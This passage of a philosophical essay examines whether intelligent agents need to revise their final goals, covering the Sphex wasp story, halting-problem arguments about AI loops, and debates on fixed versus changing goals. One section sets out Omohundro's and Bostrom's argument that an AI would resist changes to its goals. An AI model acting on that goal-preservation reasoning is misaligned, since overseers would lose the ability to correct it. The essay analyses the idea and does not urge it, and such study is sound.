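1. People's circumstances change in ways they can't foresee, so the ends that suit them now may not suit them later.
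2. They therefore need something to tell them when to drop an end and where to look for another.
3. Boredom and interest do this, and because they are involuntary, they work even on people who are committed to their present ends.
4. So an agent that has to cope with new circumstances should be able to change its ends.

But an end can suit someone only by some standard. Suppose the berry bushes in a valley die, and three foragers adapt by taking up fishing. Only the first changes her ends. She used to gather berries for their own sake, but she gets bored with searching and comes to love fishing. The second only ever wanted food, so she starts fishing as soon as the berries run out. The third still wants nothing but berries, and she fishes to stay alive until she finds another valley.

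If survival is the standard, an intelligent agent can meet it by changing its instrumental goals. If the ends themselves are the only standard, it is unclear in what sense the old ends were wrong. Millgram's argument works better as advice to a designer who can't foresee which pursuits will help in every environment. Such a designer may do well to produce creatures that pick up new pursuits, as evolution did with people. This doesn't show that an agent with a fixed goal would fail by its own standard.

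Boredom is also an unreliable guide to what to do. *Boredom and the Divided Mind* describes how boredom can make people avoid what they know would be best simply because they find it dull. A patient who skips tedious exercises after knee surgery still wants to walk, so her boredom has interfered with that end without replacing it.

An agent also doesn't have to find its terminal goal tedious to look for better methods, even if such a search resembles boredom in some ways, a resemblance Tyler argued for against Yudkowsky.

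### The wasp that supposedly never learns

A story about a digger wasp has led many people to associate fixed purposes with mindless repetition. The wasp paralyzes a cricket to feed her young, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, and checks inside before dragging it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the popular version, she will do this forever. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp genus *Sphex*, for behavior that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Daniel Dennett used the story to ask whether people might be sphexish too, but less obviously.

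One could argue from the wasp's behavior that real intelligence requires the ability to reconsider one's purposes. The wasp has a built-in purpose and can't reconsider it when an experimenter interferes. On this argument, a more complex agent with a built-in purpose would have the same weakness, though exposing it would take a cleverer trick.

The story itself is unreliable, as Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found by tracing it to its source. The version in cognitive science comes from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge probably took it from a 1931 book that also described a wasp that broke out of the routine, but he left that part out. The actual experiments had mixed results:

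| Observer | Result |
|---|---|
| Henri Fabre, 1879 | One wasp repeated the check 40 times, but wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few tries |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One wasp gave up the check after about four repeats on two days and seven on another |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | Wasps of a related species repeated the check up to 20 times before dragging the prey in |
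| Walter Teschner, 1959 | Wasps of another related species stopped after three or four repeats at most |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 broke out of the routine, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 didn't finish for other reasons |

The check sometimes has a purpose. Some of Teschner's wasps went inside to turn around, so that they could come out head first and grab their prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time kept it from getting stuck in the tunnel. On a steep slope, where prey often slides away even when no experimenter moves it, one of Teschner's wasps failed six times to grab her caterpillar in time. On the seventh try, she held it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned, and dragged it in.

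Some wasps did keep repeating themselves, but they failed to change their routine rather than their goal. A wasp that wanted to feed her young and understood what was happening would have dragged the cricket straight in. The wasps that broke the routine presumably did so without acquiring a new goal.

### Infinite loops and living minds

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that AI systems may never be free of endless loops. His 2025 essay, *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops — but conscious minds don’t*, opens with an automated jet bridge at Madrid airport that kept approaching his plane and withdrawing until a worker stepped in. One could add software that notices when the bridge is failing, but that software could fail too, and so could any software that monitored it. Seth's argument has four main steps:

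1. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether another algorithm will stop or run forever.
2. However many layers of monitoring an AI system has, it may therefore get into a loop that it doesn't detect.
3. Living creatures have to keep themselves alive from moment to moment, and this pressure forces them to find a way out of almost any loop.
4. So AI that relies on ordinary computation will lack some of the adaptability of conscious animals.

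Turing's theorem has a short proof. Suppose a detector could correctly predict whether any program would stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then runs forever if the detector predicts that it will stop and stops if the detector predicts that it won't. The detector would be wrong about this program, so no perfect detector exists.

The theorem rules out a single detector that is right about every program, but many particular loops are easy to detect. It also applies to idealized machines with unlimited memory. If a program has finite memory and no outside input, one can run two copies of it, one twice as fast as the other. If the program ever starts to loop, the two copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time, which reveals the loop. (For a large program this could take far too long to be useful.)

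An agent can also abandon a method without knowing whether it would run forever. The jet bridge could call a worker after five failed attempts. A time limit might cut off a method just before it succeeds, but the agent can come back to it with a longer limit. Suppose a robot has two methods, one of which would succeed after 10 minutes. The robot tries each for 1 minute, then each for 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, starting over every time. It will succeed within 56 minutes, even if the other method never ends and the robot can't tell which is which.

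Randomness helps too. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of breaking the pattern, an agent has about a 0.6 percent chance of still being stuck after 100 attempts. Agents can also learn to avoid loops, as they did in the DeLoop experiments. None of these measures guarantees that an agent will never get stuck, but animals can get stuck too. Seth concedes that brain damage, obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction can make people repeat the same behavior. He regards these as disturbances of normal function, but a jet bridge's fault could also be described as a disturbance of its normal function.

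The part of Seth's argument about time is harder to assess. He points out that a computation is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps. But a robot can read a clock and track its battery, which is enough to enforce a deadline. Seth also hypothesizes that fully escaping loops may require consciousness.

In any case, the argument is about computation and is no reason to think that changing goals would help. A program that rewrites its own goals is still a program, and it could get stuck while choosing a new goal. Seth even says that living things escape loops because of the "constant, time-pressured imperative" to stay alive. If that is right, animals avoid getting stuck partly because one of their aims never changes.

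### Creativity and autonomy

The physicist David Deutsch regards the ability to create new explanations as the core of general intelligence. A mind with this ability can criticize any idea, including the idea that a goal is worth pursuing. People with a natural fear of heights can learn to love skydiving, for example. On this view, an agent's original goals don't limit which goals it can later adopt, and a mind that could never question them would lack full general intelligence.

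However, an agent can question a goal without giving it up. A paperclip maximizer might understand every argument for valuing friendship and even predict which ones would persuade people, but whether they persuaded it would depend on what it already cared about. Likewise, the skydiver may have overcome her fear because she wanted excitement, in which case she changed one desire to serve another. If "full intelligence" includes choosing one's own goals, then a fixed-goal agent lacks it by definition, but we can't infer from this whether it would run out of new theorems to prove.

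Wolfhart Totschnig made a more specific argument in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He noted that engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without human guidance, whereas philosophers usually mean that an agent decides for itself what to aim for. He argued that a general AI could become autonomous in the philosophers' sense:

1. An agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world.
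2. A general intelligence will revise that picture, sometimes radically.
3. After such a revision, the old goal may no longer make sense as it stood.
4. So the agent may come to change its final goal as it learns.

Suppose eighteenth-century engineers built an agent to keep as much caloric as possible in a house. Caloric was supposed to be the fluid that makes things hot. When the agent learns that no such fluid exists, it might decide to keep the house warm instead. If it wanted warmth all along, its terminal goal hasn't changed, and it has only corrected its description of that goal. But if it wanted the fluid itself, every action is equally useless to it, so it has no reason to do anything rather than stand still.

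A fixed goal could lead to idleness in this way, though the agent would have settled rather than become stuck. Changing the goal would make the agent act again, but so would describing the original goal more carefully when designing the agent. Totschnig's argument therefore shows that a goal may change as an agent learns, but not that the agent needs a new goal every time its understanding improves.

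### Does a fixed set of values rule out open-endedness?

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, go further and argue that a fixed value vector can't sustain open-endedness. A value vector is a list of numbers that stand for needs such as health, wealth and peace. The term comes from an earlier design for AI agents, in which an agent could change which needs took priority but couldn't add new ones. Its designers had predicted that agents would stop improving once their basic needs were met.

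The argument that fixed purposes run out assumes that more experience never makes a learner worse and that performance has an upper limit. These assumptions imply that performance must level off, but not that the agent runs out of things to learn. In Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches, the reward at each step is 0 or 1, so performance has an upper limit, but there is always another switch to learn about.

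Hegelich and colleagues also assume that a purpose determines which information is relevant to the agent. But relevance depends on what the agent knows. A report on magnetism is irrelevant to a paperclip maker until it learns that magnets can sort iron ore from rock.

The paper requires an open-ended system to keep transforming its own purposes, so an agent with a fixed purpose is excluded by definition, however inventive it is. The paper says this definition follows from its earlier reasoning, but that reasoning consists of principles it calls "design interpretations", and it describes its section on fixed purposes as a design rationale, not a formal theory.

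The theorem concerns closed systems, which get no outside information. Suppose a closed, deterministic program takes 10,000 bits to write down, including its starting state, and its history must gain at least one bit per step that couldn't be worked out from what came before. After 20,000 steps, no description of the history could be shorter than 20,000 bits. But running the program for 20,000 steps would reproduce the history, and the program and the number of steps together take only about 10,030 bits to describe. So no closed program can produce such a history.

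The theorem also applies to a closed program that rewrites its own goals by a fixed rule. It doesn't apply to a fixed-goal agent that keeps receiving new information from outside, and Hegelich and colleagues list such information among the ways to avoid the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't prove the claim about fixed values, which is partly a definition and partly a design proposal.

Although they want every purpose to be open to revision, their own proposal also gives the agent a built-in, unchanging directive to construct new purposes whenever it exhausts its existing ones. One could describe such an agent as having a fixed terminal goal of finding new purposes, which it pursues by adopting one project after another.

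### Why an agent would protect its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent agent would try to keep its goals. He imagined an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. Bostrom made the same point in *The Superintelligent Will* and called this tendency "goal-content integrity".

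The argument depends on the agent judging the change by its present goal. Suppose an agent expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and 1,000 stamps and no paperclips if it switches to valuing stamps. It would be pleased with the stamps after the switch, but it now values only paperclips, so it refuses to switch. For the same reason, Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people.

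Omohundro and Bostrom recognized exceptions. An agent might care about having certain goals, or it might save memory by dropping a goal that no longer affects its choices. It could also gain by changing its goals if others can read them. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy an agent's 1,000 paperclips unless it hands over 600. If the agent wants only paperclips, it hands them over, because keeping 400 is better than keeping none. If it had already given itself an overwhelming desire never to give in to threats, and the rival could see this, the rival would have had no reason to make the threat.

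In that case the agent changes its terminal goal because the change serves the old goal. This differs from Millgram's idea that an agent should drop an end because the end has stopped being interesting. A pure paperclip maximizer would have no reason to switch to stamps just because paperclip-making had become routine.

### Would advanced AI have fixed goals at all?

An agent can want to protect its goal only if it already has one. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned the assumption that advanced AI would have a fixed goal. Many writers on AI risk pictured such an AI as a set of skills inside a "wrapper", an outer process that directs all of them toward one unchanging goal. People have no such wrapper. Their goals change over time, often with their approval, and they have still become far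 more capable than other apes. Nostalgebraist asked why evolution or training would produce a wrapper, and added that an AI without one might be open to persuasion.

Rob Bensinger answered that goals may start out unstable and become stable because agents with stable goals are better at getting what they want. He compared an agent with changing goals to someone named Alice who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice wants to chain up or cure the werewolf, and the werewolf has its own plans for Alice. They might also agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals.

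In his reply, Quintin Pope doubted that learning systems have one goal to protect. He argued that they acquire many values, which become active in different situations and change with experience. An agent that enters an unfamiliar area may need a new value. For example, someone with ordinary moral beliefs who has to choose between charities might adopt a form of utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being. They might then limit it where it conflicts with their older convictions. Pope thought that any system capable of learning values would tend to do something similar.

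Others took positions in between. Jacob Pfau found it plausible that the first transformative AI would lack a single terminal goal but that a sufficiently advanced AI would have one. The user TekhneMakre noted that a mind that kept changing its pursuits would still seek many of the same useful means, and that no theorem shows that agents without a consistent goal are unstable. For instance, an agent satisfied with any good enough outcome may have no reason to rebuild itself.

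Roger Dearnaley described another possibility, an agent that tries to do what people want but is uncertain what that is. It would revise its estimate of their wishes as it learned more. Someone who looked only at the estimate would think the agent's goals had changed, but its terminal goal of doing what people want could stay fixed.

Bensinger's argument gives a reason to expect pressure toward stable goals, but its strength depends on how much an agent loses by conflicting with its later self and whether it can modify itself to prevent that conflict. Pope's view fits people better, and people are the only clear example so far of generally capable minds that formed without a designer. The debate therefore doesn't settle how common agents with fixed goals will be.

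One of Bensinger's examples also shows that changing goals can cause repetition. Every month, Alice turns a switch on while she is human and turns it off when she becomes a werewolf at the full moon. The cycle would end if she settled on one lasting goal.
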